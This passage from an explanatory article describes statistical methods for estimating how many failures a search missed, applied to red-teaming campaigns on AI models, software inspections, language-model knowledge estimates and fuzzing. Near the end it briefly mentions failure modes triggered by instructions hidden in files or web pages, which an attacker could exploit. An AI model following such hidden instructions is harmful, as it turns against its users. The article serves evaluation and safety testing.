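where M is the number that A found, n the number that B found, m the number that both found, and N the estimated total. Statisticians call this the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It also fills the empty cell in this table:

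| | B found it | B missed it |
|---|---|---|
| A found it | 12 | 28 |
| A missed it | 18 | ? |

missed by both = (only A found × only B found) ÷ both found = 28 × 18 ÷ 12 = 42

By this estimate, A's recall is 40 percent, as in the leave-out-uniques test, and not the 69 percent that A scored against the pool.

The teams don't have to be equally skilled, but other conditions matter. Geer's list for frogs includes a population that stays the same between catches, marking that doesn't change the frogs' behaviour, and an equal chance of catching any frog. For red teams, the developer must not repair the model between the two searches, A must not tell B what it found, and all failure modes must be equally easy to find. Teams can meet the first two conditions with some discipline, but some failure modes are almost always easier to find than others.

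### Chapman's estimate and its margin of error

The simple formula is biased when the counts are small, and it gives no answer if the lists have nothing in common. The statistician Douglas Chapman published a correction in 1951:

N = (M + 1)(n + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

variance = (M + 1)(n + 1)(M − m)(n − m) ÷ ((m + 1)² × (m + 2))

This reduces the estimate for the frogs from 424 to 377. For the campaign, it gives 41 × 31 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 97 failure modes. The variance is 271, so the standard error is about 16.5 and a rough 95 percent range is 65 to 129. The teams together missed about 39 failure modes, with a range of 7 to 71. A's recall is about 41 percent, with a range of 31 to 62 percent.

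That range accounts only for chance variation, not for mistakes in deciding which findings match, and the estimate is very sensitive to those mistakes. If a stricter reviewer ruled that 4 of the 12 shared findings were different failure modes, the overlap would drop to 8 and Chapman's estimate would rise to 140. If a more lenient reviewer found 4 more matches, the estimate would fall to 74.

### A literature search with few gaps

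The method works best when two thorough searches look for a well-defined kind of item. Spoor, Airey and colleagues looked for every report of a randomised controlled trial in the journal Diabetic Medicine from January 1984 to October 1994 (*Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, 1996). They searched the medical database Medline and separately went through the journal by hand. *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches* (Airey, Spoor and colleagues) reports that 115 trials turned up in both searches, 35 only in Medline and 8 only in the hand search.

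Both formulas give a total of 160 trials, with a 95 percent range of 158 to 164. The two searches had found 158 between them, so they had missed about 2, with a range of 0 to 6. By this estimate, Medline's recall was 94 percent and the hand search's was 77 percent.

Spoor and colleagues blamed human error for the trials that the hand search missed. The Medline search missed trials that were poorly indexed, either because no suitable heading existed at the time or because the abstract didn't describe the study's design. These different causes make it more plausible that the searches failed independently. Still, a badly written report could mislead both an indexer and a tired reader, and no third search was done to check the estimate.

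### When one team's finds predict the other's

Spoor and colleagues warn that the estimate is too low if items found in one search are more likely than the rest to turn up in the other. This positive dependence raises the overlap, so the searches look more complete than they are. Negative dependence lowers the overlap and makes the estimate too high.

An odds ratio, θ, measures the strength of the dependence. It is the odds that B finds an item that A found, divided by the odds that B finds an item that A missed. If θ is 1, the searches are independent. Otherwise,

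missed by both = θ × (only A found × only B found) ÷ both found

The table shows how much the answer depends on θ.

| θ | Campaign: missed by both | Campaign: share found | Diabetes trials: missed by both | Diabetes trials: share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 21 | 73% | 1 | 99% |
| 1 | 42 | 58% | 2 | 98% |
| 2 | 84 | 41% | 5 | 97% |
| 5 | 210 | 22% | 12 | 93% |

The literature search appears to have found most of the trials even if there was strong dependence, because few trials turned up in only one of the searches. The red teams' coverage could be high or low, depending on θ. Calculating θ requires the number that both teams missed, so we can't tell from the two lists which row is right.

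Searches by red teams that use the same published tricks will usually be positively dependent. But a manager who gives one team cybersecurity and the other biology to avoid duplicated work creates negative dependence. If the teams' lists then have nothing in common, that is a result of how the manager divided the work, not evidence of a huge number of undiscovered failures.

The campaign's other two teams show both problems. The third team learned its methods from A, and 30 of its 32 finds were among the 58 from A and B. From these counts, Chapman's formula gives an estimated total of 62, with an upper limit of 66. The fourth team then used a different kind of attack and raised the number of known failure modes to 81, so that narrow range was wrong.

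The fourth team's 25 finds include only 4 of the 60 from the first three teams, which gives an estimated total of 316, with a range from 98 to 535. The estimate may be too high because the fourth team searched where the others hadn't. An evaluator who believes the first comparison is biased downwards and this one upwards might treat 62 and 316 as rough limits, but the lists don't prove either belief.

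### Easy and hard items

Two teams that never share anything can still have dependent results if some items are easier to find than others. Suppose a model has 60 easy failure modes, which each team finds with probability 1/2, and 240 hard ones, which each team finds with probability 1/40. The teams work independently. On average, each finds 30 easy ones and 6 hard ones, a total of 36. They share 60 × 1/4 = 15 easy ones and 240 × 1/1600 = 0.15 hard ones. The estimate is

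36 × 36 ÷ 15.15 = 86

when the true total is 300. The overlap consists almost entirely of easy items, so each team's hit rate on the other's finds is about 42 percent, but its hit rate on everything is 12 percent.

With 36 finds each and 15 in common, Chapman's formula gives a 95 percent range of 61 to 108 for the total. This range does not correct the error in the estimate, and collecting more data of the same kind would only narrow it around the wrong number.

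The size of the error follows from the definition. If A and B have their own chances of finding each item, the expected counts give

estimate = N ÷ (1 + c ÷ (ā × b̄))

where ā and b̄ are the teams' average chances and c is the covariance between their chances across all the items. The covariance is positive if items that are easy for A also tend to be easy for B. In the example, both averages are 0.12 and c is 0.0361, so the estimate is 300 ÷ 3.51, or 86 again.

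If one team has the same chance of finding every item, c is zero and the estimate is about right, no matter how much the other team's chances vary from item to item. A random sample of documents meets this condition, but red teams have no list of failure modes to sample from.

### Capture-recapture in design reviews

Software engineers tried the method decades before anyone had an AI model to test. At AT&T Bell Laboratories, engineers reviewed a program's design before meeting to discuss it. Vander Wiel and Votta, who worked there, treated each reviewer's list of faults as a catch and used the overlap between lists to estimate how many faults the review had missed (*Assessing software designs using capture-recapture methods*, 1993). Geer explains that Bell Labs had been using a quota that required reviewers to find a number of faults per page between a fixed minimum and maximum. Such a quota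 measures how busy reviewers were and can't be used to estimate how many faults remain.

Vander Wiel and Votta knew that design reviews did not satisfy the assumptions of wildlife studies. They simulated reviews with faults of varying difficulty and reviewers of varying ability, because in real reviews they could not control how easy the faults were to find or obtain enough reviews for a proper experiment. According to Geer, they advised sorting the faults into groups of about equal difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. Each group has to be large enough that different reviewers find some of the same faults in it.

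In the example with 300 failure modes, estimating the easy and hard groups separately gives the correct totals with expected counts. The easy group gives 30 × 30 ÷ 15 = 60, and the hard group gives 6 × 6 ÷ 0.15 = 240. But the actual overlap between two teams has to be a whole number, and there is an 86 percent chance that they share no hard failure modes. If that happens and each team found 6 hard ones, Chapman's formula estimates 48 hard failure modes instead of 240. The evaluator would also have to know which failure modes are hard.

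Later studies of software inspections mostly found that the estimates were too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* tested several models on data from actual inspections. With fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough, and the underestimates were substantial. *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) recommends a model that allows some defects to be easier to find than others, used with the jackknife estimator. The jackknife relies on the number of defects that only a few inspectors found.

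If the estimates are usually too low, past errors might show how much to raise them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, improved their estimates with a correction based on experience. *A comprehensive evaluation* also tried to calibrate its models on errors from earlier inspections, but found theoretical limits to this approach, which the data confirmed. Calibration is harder for red teams because it requires past campaigns in which somebody eventually learned the true total.

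### What a third list can repair

With two lists, an evaluator has three counts, for the items that only A found, only B found, and both found. Three counts are too few to estimate both the number of missing items and the dependence between the lists. Adding a third list, from team C, gives seven counts. Statisticians usually analyse these with a log-linear model, which represents the logarithm of each expected count as the sum of a baseline term, a term for each list that includes the items, and a term for each pair of lists that both include them. A pair's term is the logarithm of its odds ratio, so the model can allow for dependence between two lists, for example because A trained C.

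A model with all three pairs has seven terms, exactly as many as there are counts. Its estimate of the number that all three teams missed is

missed by all = (x_A × x_B × x_C × x_ABC) ÷ (x_AB × x_AC × x_BC)

where x_A is the number that only A found, x_AB the number that A and B found but C did not, and x_ABC the number that all three found.

This requires the dependence between A and B to be equally strong among the items C found and the items C missed. An eighth term could represent a difference, but estimating it would require an eighth count, the unknown number of items that A, B and C all missed. Adding more lists never removes this problem, since there is always one more possible term than there are counts. Theodoro (2026) notes in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* that the total therefore depends on an assumption the data cannot test.

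Suppose a third team searches in the example with 60 easy and 240 hard failure modes, and has the same chances as the other two. On average, the three teams together find 70 failure modes and miss 230. The formula gives an estimate of 39 missed, for a total of 109. That is closer than 86, but still only a little over a third of the true 300. The pair terms allow for some of the dependence that comes from difficulty, but they can't show how many items almost no one finds.

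Adding a different kind of search can help much more than adding another similar one. Theodoro tested this on records of what AI agents had done, in a system that also kept a complete count, which ranged from 316 to 353 actions per run. Two activity logs lost records when the components that delivered them went down together. A third source, the final state of the agents' working environment, instead missed actions that later ones had overwritten or undone.

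With the two logs alone, Chapman's estimate was too low by 54 actions on average, and its 95 percent range contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. When Theodoro added the final state as a third source and used a log-linear model that let the two logs depend on each other, the range contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs. Theodoro had excluded 23 other runs for technical faults, and counting those as failures gives 269 of 300. The model gives the same point estimate as merging the two logs into one list and comparing that list with the final state, so most of the improvement came from adding a source with different weaknesses.

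In simulations, Theodoro also made the logs more likely to lose actions that the final state couldn't show. When that loss was a fifth higher, ranges that should have contained the true count 95 percent of the time did so only 19 percent of the time. The ranges were barely wider than before, so an analyst would have had no warning. In one set of simulations, matching records by what the action did rather than by exact identifier reduced how often the ranges contained the true count from 95 to 40 percent. Reviewers who compare red teams' reports could face the same problem because they have no exact identifiers.

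### Overlap between AI searches

Geer proposed in 2015 that three or more independent teams try to break into the same system, so that its undiscovered vulnerabilities could be estimated from the overlap in their findings. No one appears to have published such an estimate for red teams' findings about a model's behaviour. Theodoro cites similar work, including a 2026 preprint that uses capture-recapture to estimate how complete an AI security audit of a web application is. Another project used capture-recapture with AI judges to count wrongly labelled data. The resulting ranges were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

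The Revelio results from Hou and colleagues allow a rough estimate for software vulnerabilities. Revelio shared 53 of its 175 finds with the three other agents, which between them found 55 to 86. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is between

175 × 55 ÷ 53 = 182 and 175 × 86 ÷ 53 = 284

and Revelio's recall is between 96 and 62 percent.

Even this wide range is hard to trust, because all but 2 of the other agents' finds were among the 100 known vulnerabilities, so the estimate mainly measures how good Revelio is at finding those. If we follow Vander Wiel and Votta's advice and estimate the rest separately, we have to compare Revelio's 106 with Claude Code's 2. Two vulnerabilities are far too few to support an estimate, since Chapman's formula gives a total of 106 if Revelio also found both of them, about 160 if it found one, and 320 if it found neither.

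The two-list estimate also comes out too low in a test with a known answer. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) ran five AI set-ups on an old version of wolfSSL, a cryptography library, and checked the findings against 64 vulnerabilities that its makers disclosed later. Two set-ups of the researchers' own tool found 35 of these between them, OpenAI's Codex found 22, and all five set-ups together found 43. The tool and Codex must therefore have shared at least 14 (35 + 22 − 43), so the estimate can't be higher than 35 × 22 ÷ 14, or 55. Even if they shared only 14, the estimate would predict that the two had missed 12 vulnerabilities, when they had missed 21.

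Four of the vulnerabilities that every set-up missed were in a header file and assembly code, which none of the tools could read. No set-up could have found them, so they would not have affected the overlap however many times Wu and colleagues had repeated the scans.

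## What can rarely seen results reveal about those never seen?

Capture-recapture needs at least two searches, but a single search can also yield an estimate of what it missed if it can return the same item more than once. More searching of the same kind will probably add little once almost every result repeats an earlier one. But if many items have appeared only once, there are probably others like them that haven't appeared yet.

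In the early 1940s, the naturalist Alexander Corbet came home from two years of trapping butterflies in British Malaya and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another trip would yield (Eriksson, 2026, *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*). Bradley Efron and Ronald Thisted later asked how many words Shakespeare knew but never used. In their data, his known works contain 31,534 different words, of which 14,376 appear once and 4,343 appear twice (*The Statistical Compass*, 2026).

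### The chance that the next result is new

Suppose an evaluator samples prompts at random from a fixed source and collects 1,000 responses in which a model fails. Each response shows one failure mode, and a reviewer identifies 80 distinct modes. Of these, 30 appear exactly once, which makes them singletons, and 10 appear twice.

The missing mass is the probability that the next sample shows an item not seen before. I. J. Good published an estimate of it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing:

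missing mass ≈ f₁ ÷ n = 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3%

Here f₁ is the number of singletons and n is the number of samples. To see why this works, we can set aside one of the 1,000 responses and compare it with the other 999. It shows a new failure mode only if that mode is a singleton, which is true of 30 of the responses. If all the responses are independent draws from the same source, the next one also has about a 3 percent chance of showing a new failure mode, because comparing it with 1,000 responses instead of 999 makes little difference.

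The estimate is slightly too high on average, by at most 1/n. The error in any one sample can be much larger. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee, due to McAllester and Ortiz, that holds for any distribution of items. With probability at least 1 − γ, the error is no more than

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(4/γ) ÷ n)

For 1,000 samples and 95 percent confidence, the margin is 0.16, so the guarantee is only that the missing mass is below about 19 percent. Reducing the margin to one percentage point would take about 257,000 samples. A common large-sample approximation is less conservative and gives a range of about 1.6 to 4.4 percent.

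The 3 percent applies to failing responses. If the evaluator needed 50,000 prompts to collect 1,000 failures, the chance that the next prompt reveals a new failure mode is 30 in 50,000, or 0.06 percent.

### A lower limit on the number of unseen items

A missing mass of 3 percent could consist of 30 failure modes that each occur once in 1,000 samples, or 3,000 that each occur once in 100,000. In 1984, the statistician Anne Chao derived a lower limit on their number from the singletons and the f₂ items that appeared twice:

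unseen items ≥ f₁² ÷ (2 × f₂) = 30² ÷ 20 = 45

The model therefore has at least about 125 failure modes of the kind this source of prompts can reveal. *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation* (Schmitz and Rahmann, 2025) explains the formula. If every item turns up at the same average rate λ, the expected number of items seen once is λ times the number unseen, and the expected number seen twice is λ/2 times the number seen once. Eliminating λ gives the formula. If some items are rarer than others, the expected number of unseen items is higher than the formula gives, so the result is a lower limit. It can still be too high in a particular sample, because f₁ and f₂ vary by chance.

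A corrected version, f₁(f₁ − 1) ÷ (2(f₂ + 1)), also works when no item has appeared exactly twice. It gives an estimate of about 40 unseen failure modes in the example. For Shakespeare, Chao's original formula gives an estimate of about 23,800 words that he knew but did not use.

The true number can be far above the lower limit. Schmitz and Rahmann tested 20 estimators on simulated populations of 10,000 species, with nine mixtures of common and rare species. Chao's estimator was among the most accurate when the species were about equally common. It was too low when a few species dominated and many were rare, and the shortfall was worst when the sample contained only 1 to 5 percent of the population. No formula based on these counts can give an upper limit without further assumptions, because a sample of 1,000 draws looks much the same whether or not the population includes a million items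 that each occur once in a trillion draws.

Errors in checking can instead make the estimate too high. Biologists who count gene sequences often discard singletons because many are sequencing errors. A verifier that occasionally accepts false findings also adds singletons, because the same false finding is unlikely to turn up twice. If 10 of the 30 singletons in the example were mistakes, removing them would lower Chao's estimate from 45 unseen failure modes to 20.

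### How far ahead the counts can predict

Corbet's question was about the next trip, not about every species in Malaya. Eriksson distinguishes the number of items that one could ever discover from the number that a search of a given length will discover. Good and George Toulmin gave an estimate for the second in 1956. If the next search is *t* times as long as the first, then

new items ≈ f₁*t* − f₂*t*² + f₃*t*³ − f₄*t*⁴ + …

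The first term gives the number of new items expected if they keep appearing at the Good-Turing rate, and the other terms adjust for changes in that rate as the search goes on. Suppose in the example 5 failure modes appeared three times, 3 appeared four times, 2 appeared five times, and the other 30 appeared more than ten times each. For another 1,000 samples, *t* is 1 and the estimate is 30 − 10 + 5 − 3 + 2 = 24 new failure modes, if the terms for the common failure modes cancel out.

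The formula becomes unreliable when *t* is greater than 1, because the powers of *t* then grow without limit. When predicting for another 3,000 samples (*t* = 3), a failure mode that had appeared 30 times would subtract 3³⁰, or about 200 trillion, from the estimate.

Efron and Thisted's remedy, now called the smoothed Good-Toulmin estimator, uses only the first *k* counts and shrinks the later ones. The weight on the number of items seen *s* times is

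h_s = −(−*t*)^s × P(B ≥ s)

where B is the number of heads in *k* tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability 1/(1 + *t*). An alternative is to assume that the frequencies of rare items follow a power law, so that the list keeps growing at a predictable rate. With S items seen so far, Eriksson's version of that estimate is

new items ≈ S × ((1 + *t*)^α − 1), with α = f₁ ÷ S

The table applies both methods to the example.

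| Further samples | Smoothed, *k* = 6 | Smoothed, *k* = 8 | Smoothed, *k* = 10 | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23 | 23 | 24 | 24 |
| 3,000 | 48 | 53 | 64 | 55 |
| 100,000 | 94 | 136 | 301 | 372 |

The methods' estimates agree for the next 1,000 samples and are fairly close for the next 3,000. For the next 100,000, the highest estimate is four times the lowest. The estimate of 301 is also very unstable. It would drop to 110 if just one of the common failure modes had appeared exactly six times.

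The data limit how well rarely seen results can predict those never seen, and better formulas can't remove that limit. The original Good-Toulmin formula is reliable until the sample has about doubled. Eriksson explains that, beyond that point, the range over which any method can predict well grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, unless the analyst assumes something about the rare items, such as a power law. In Schmitz and Rahmann's simulations, the best methods gave accurate totals for samples up to about ten times as large as the first. Smoothed Good-Toulmin estimators were accurate on many tests, but with small samples they sometimes gave totals that were far too high or no usable answer.

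### KnowSum's count of theorems

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used the smoothed estimator to measure how much language models know beyond what they reveal in tests. Their method, KnowSum, has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question many times.
2. Check each answer against outside sources and discard the invalid ones.
3. Group answers that mean the same thing, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras".
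4. Count how many items appeared once, twice, three times and so on.
5. Estimate how many new items would appear in a search 100 times as long, and add them to the number seen.

For theorems, the prompt asked for 20 names and encouraged the model to vary them and include rare ones. The plan was to give it to each of nine models 30,000 times. A name counted if it matched a page on Wikipedia, MathSciNet or ProofWiki, and names that led to the same page counted as one theorem. The stricter of two rules also required the page's name to contain the word "theorem". These are the results for seven of the models under the stricter rule.

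| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total | Share seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% |
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 59% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% |

Adding the estimated number of unseen theorems to each model's count changed the ranking. ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than ChatGPT-4o but had a lower estimated total, because it named fewer rare theorems. Gemini named the fewest theorems of the seven models, yet its estimated total was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3 or Claude.

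Li and colleagues did the same for human diseases, with 3,000 requests for 50 names each. They also estimated how many medical subject keywords a model would cover if it answered more research questions, and how many different ideas it would give for using a language model or for a language model's dream job. They concluded that models typically express only 20 to 50 percent of their estimated knowledge across these tasks.

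To check the estimator, they treated a half, a third or a quarter of the responses as the sample, predicted how many new theorems the rest would contain, and compared the prediction with the actual number. Across 100 random shuffles, the predictions closely matched the real counts. This is good evidence that KnowSum can predict the results of a further search up to three times as long as the first. The totals in the table extrapolate by a factor of 100, which nobody has tested.

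### Do the totals hold together?

One way to check the long extrapolations is to compare estimates that must be consistent. Diseases of parts of the body are a subset of all human diseases, so a model can't produce more of the first than of the second. Yet the estimates for Mistral 7B are 1,723 diseases of body parts and 1,276 diseases in all. For Qwen2.5 7B, Li and colleagues estimate that 95 diseases of body parts remain unseen, but that no diseases remain unseen overall. The estimated total for DeepSeek-V3 is 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts under the looser rule, which also accepts lemmas, laws and formulas.

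The choice of *k* can affect an estimate more than the data do. Li and colleagues chose it separately for each model and task from 6, 8 and 10, using held-out data, and found that the theorem estimates didn't depend on it much. The question-answering estimates did depend on it. DeepSeek-V3 covered 2,290 keywords and Gemini 2,222, a difference of 3 percent, but their estimated totals were 19,744 and 14,898. The estimated total was 8.62 times the observed count for DeepSeek-V3, where *k* was 8, and 6.70 times for Gemini, where *k* was 6. If every keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would give ratios of 8.65 and 6.80. So nearly all the keywords probably appeared only once, and most of the gap between the two totals comes from the setting of *k*.

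Li and colleagues chose a factor of 100 partly because the estimates levelled off when *t* reached about 80, but the formula causes some of that levelling. With *k* = 8, each singleton adds 7.57 to the estimate of unseen items when *t* is 80 and 7.65 when *t* is 100, and it can never add more than 8. The curve would therefore flatten even if the model could still name thousands of very rare theorems.

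The method also assumes that the samples are independent. The 20 names in one answer aren't, since a model that has just listed a theorem will usually list a different one next. Eriksson makes the same point about butterflies. A collector catches them in groups that share a habitat, so days are more plausibly independent than specimens. If each answer counts as one sample, KnowSum's theorem data contain at most 30,000 samples per model, not 600,000. Even the natural logarithm of 600,000 is only about 13. The theory leaves out a constant factor, so 13 isn't an exact limit on *t*, but it makes a factor of 100 look very ambitious.

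### Does KnowSum measure what a model knows?

Li (2025) later gave a talk on this work subtitled "How Much Do LLMs Actually Know?" If KnowSum answers that question, Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew 201 theorems and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model knew 1,331, which is very hard to believe. Li and colleagues point out that ChatGPT-4o's lead over ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo is expected because ChatGPT-4o had more training data. By the same reasoning, the result for Claude is evidence against the method.

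A more likely explanation is that the models differed in how much they varied their answers. DeepSeek-V3 named each of its eight favourite theorems in roughly 90 percent or more of its answers, so its lists were nearly the same each time. A model that always gives the same 20 theorems produces no singletons, and its estimated number of unseen theorems is zero, however much mathematics it can do. The small Llama model varied its answers much more. Many of the names it gave matched real theorems, but it didn't have to state or use any of them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding the theorem.

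The sample sizes seem to have differed too. Gemini named the Pythagorean theorem 30,000 times, about once per answer. Claude named it only 4,994 times, and the counts for the other theorems it named most often are also close to 5,000, so its results probably come from about 5,000 answers. A search 100 times as long as Claude's would be only a sixth as long as the one projected for Gemini.

The best evidence comes from Li and colleagues' own sensitivity tests. They found fewer theorems, and estimated lower totals, when they shortened the instructions, asked for 10 names instead of 20, lowered the temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are), or stopped the model from choosing unlikely words. None of these changes affects what the model learned in training, so an estimate of its knowledge should have stayed the same, apart from chance. They responded by using the settings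 that gave the highest totals, which is sensible elicitation, but another prompt might have raised the totals further.

KnowSum estimates what a particular prompt, at a particular temperature, would eventually produce. If the prompt asks for famous theorems, an obscure one may have almost no chance of appearing, and a theorem that can't appear has no effect on the singletons. An evaluator could test knowledge of theorems more directly by asking each model about all 2,558 entries in the reference sources with "theorem" in the name.

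Evaluators can still use such an estimate to decide what to do next. If only 1 in 1,000 results from a red-teaming set-up is a singleton, running the same set-up again is probably a waste of money, and the evaluator should try a different one. But the low rate is not evidence that another set-up will find nothing new.

Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) are more careful about this in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a study of how well models can convey concepts to one another. To find the best prompts, they collected short instructions that improved a model's performance, then applied Chao's estimator to estimate the total number of such instructions. For the same task, the estimate was 337 when a small model, Qwen3-8B, proposed the instructions and 1,061 when a leading model did. They say their estimates cover only instructions that their own sampling process has yet to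 draw, not those that every possible process would miss.

### When do two results count as the same item?

The number of singletons depends heavily on how the reviewer groups the results. In the example with 1,000 responses, suppose a second reviewer decides that 20 of the 30 singletons are really 10 failure modes that each appeared twice, leaving 10 singletons and 20 failure modes seen twice. The missing mass falls from 3 percent to 1 percent, and Chao's lower limit falls from 45 unseen failure modes to 2.5, although the responses are the same.

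Spangher and colleagues measured this effect on five tasks, with 180 proposed instructions for each. They grouped instructions by word overlap, which is the number of words two instructions share divided by the number of distinct words across the two. When instructions needed at least 50 percent overlap to count as the same, nearly every one was unique. The estimated chance that the next would be new stayed close to 100 percent, so the supply looked unlimited. With a 25 percent threshold, they estimated totals between 191 and 550 from the same data.

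If all 180 instructions were singletons, the corrected version of Chao's formula would give 180 × 179 ÷ 2, or 16,110 unseen instructions, which would mostly reflect how strict the rule is. The estimates were unstable even with a fixed rule. The total of 337 came from three runs, and leaving out one run at a time gave totals from 159 to 498.

The effect also occurs in sensor data. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) studied systems that recognise a person's activity from wearable sensors. They divided 14 activities into 44 and then 78 states by adding the tilt of the sensor and the intensity of the movement. The recordings stayed the same, but each division increased the estimated probability of encountering a state with too little data.

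Evaluators should fix the rule for deciding whether a failure is new before they look at the results, and report estimates for a stricter and a looser version. They also need a method that handles samples with several failures, because the standard Good-Turing estimate assumes one item per sample. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) provides upper bounds on the probability of a new failure that allow for such samples and stay valid however often an evaluator checks them. In one test, a program treated a failure as new if its description wasn't similar enough to any earlier one, and the bound held. But the test used the same similarity rule to calculate the true probability, so a different rule would have given a different value.

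### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

For a release decision, the missing mass may be more useful than a count of unseen items. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) point out in *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* that ten defects in an obscure menu affect fewer people than one on the sign-in screen. They propose the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the chance that a user will meet a defect that testing missed. If 1,000 encounters with defects in a trial version include 30 defects seen only once, the bound is 3 percent of encounters with defects.

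The bound doesn't require a model of the program's structure or any assumption about how many defects exist. It also covers defects that users can reach only by way of another undiscovered defect, because no more users can reach the hidden one than reach the one in front of it. However, it depends on several other conditions:

- The encounters must be independent draws from the people who will use the released software.
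- The data must include every encounter. Public bug reports won't do, because people usually report a defect once no matter how many users have met it, which makes almost everything a singleton.
- The software must stay the same. Repairing a defect can expose others behind it, so the developer has to collect new data and calculate the bound again.

Even when these conditions hold, the result is an upper bound only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas tested it on simulated software with 20 equally common defects. With 25 encounters, the average estimate was 29.3 percent and the average true value was 27.7 percent, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53 percent of the simulations. With 100 encounters, that share rose to 89 percent. In about 89 percent of those simulations, however, all 20 defects had already appeared, so the estimate could not be too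 low. When at least one defect was still missing, the estimate was nearly always too low. A developer who wants protection in a particular case has to add a margin for sampling error.

The bound also gives a harmless glitch the same weight as a serious failure. Rare items may even matter more than common ones. On four of the five tasks that Spangher and colleagues analysed, instructions found only once improved performance more than those found at least three times.

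An AI developer could apply the bound to a random sample of real conversations to estimate how often ordinary users will meet a new kind of failure, provided a reviewer can recognise the failures in the sample. The estimate would be of little use for judging the risk from attackers, who look for failures that ordinary users almost never trigger. For example, if almost no ordinary user hides instructions in files or web pages, the fourth team's 21 new failure modes in the invented campaign would hardly change the estimate, but an attacker who knew the technique could trigger them at will.

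## What goes wrong when a search learns from its own finds?

The Good-Turing estimate and related estimates assume that every sample comes from the same probability distribution. A red team breaks that assumption whenever it builds its next attempts on an attack that worked. Researchers have studied the resulting errors most closely in fuzzing, the automatic testing of software with generated inputs.

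A fuzzer is a program that feeds generated inputs to the software under test and checks for crashes and other errors. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues report in *Reachable Coverage* that Google's OSS-Fuzz service found about 41,000 bugs in over 650 open-source projects in its first five years. But when a fuzzer has run for a week without finding a bug, the tester can't tell whether the software has none or the search was too short.

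*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) proposes treating the problem as species discovery. Each test input is like an animal an ecologist catches, and the set of all possible inputs is like the rainforest. A species is whatever the tester wants to discover, such as a branch of the program's code or a kind of memory error. Testers can then use the methods for estimating unseen species to estimate unseen program behaviour.

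### Why new code puts a limit on new bugs

Residual risk is the probability that the next input triggers a bug nobody has found yet. If a fuzzer has found no bugs, there are no singletons among them from which to estimate this risk. Testers therefore look at coverage, meaning which parts of the code the inputs have run. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, set out the relationship:

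residual risk ≤ discovery probability ≤ coverage rate

The discovery probability is the chance that the next input reveals anything new, and the coverage rate is the average number of new things per input. Suppose 100 of the next 100,000 inputs reveal something new. Those 100 inputs reveal 500 new things in total, and 2 of the inputs trigger a new bug. The discovery probability is then 100 in 100,000, the coverage rate is 500 per 100,000, and the residual risk is 2 in 100,000.

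If bugs count as discoveries, every new bug is a discovery, so residual risk can't be higher than the discovery probability. A tester who tracks only code coverage loses this guarantee, because a new input can cause a crash on a line that ran safely with earlier inputs, for example by making it divide by zero.

### How success changes the probabilities

A blackbox fuzzer ignores the results of its earlier tests, so the chance of each discovery stays the same. Most modern fuzzers are greybox fuzzers, which work roughly like this:

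1. The tester supplies a few starting inputs, called seeds.
2. The fuzzer picks a seed, changes it at random and runs the result.
3. If the changed input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it as another seed.
4. The fuzzer returns to step 2 with the larger collection.

*Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with a program that checks a web request's method, then its path, then its login token. Suppose a simplified version crashes if all three are right. A random change has a one-in-a-million chance of correcting the method, a one-in-a-thousand chance of correcting the path, and the same one-in-a-thousand chance of correcting the token.

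If the seed has the wrong method, path and token, each input from a blackbox fuzzer has a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing the crash. A greybox fuzzer keeps the first request that has the right method. Requests built on that one need only the right path and token, so each has a one-in-a-million chance. Once the fuzzer also has the right path, the chance is one in a thousand, a billion times higher than at the start, even though the program hasn't changed.

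Suppose the fuzzer gets the method right for the first time after a million inputs, and the code it reaches is the only singleton. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next input reveals something new is then one in a million. But if the fuzzer builds that input from the request it just saved, the chance of getting past the path check is one in a thousand. The estimate is a thousand times too low because nearly all the data come from before the fuzzer got the method right.

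This error is called adaptive bias. Böhme knew about it in 2018, but when he ran the greybox fuzzer AFL on six programs for a total of 8.2 months, he found the estimates reasonably accurate. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz concluded that estimators designed for blackbox fuzzing substantially understate the true risk in greybox fuzzing. If an engineer stops when the estimated risk reaches an acceptable level, the true risk might not reach that level without a campaign orders of magnitude longer.

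### Two estimators that allow for learning

Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of estimator. One of them, the reset estimator, uses only data collected since the fuzzer added a recent seed, on the grounds that the probabilities change only when the collection of seeds changes.

The mean local estimator makes a separate estimate for each seed and averages them according to how often the fuzzer picks each one:

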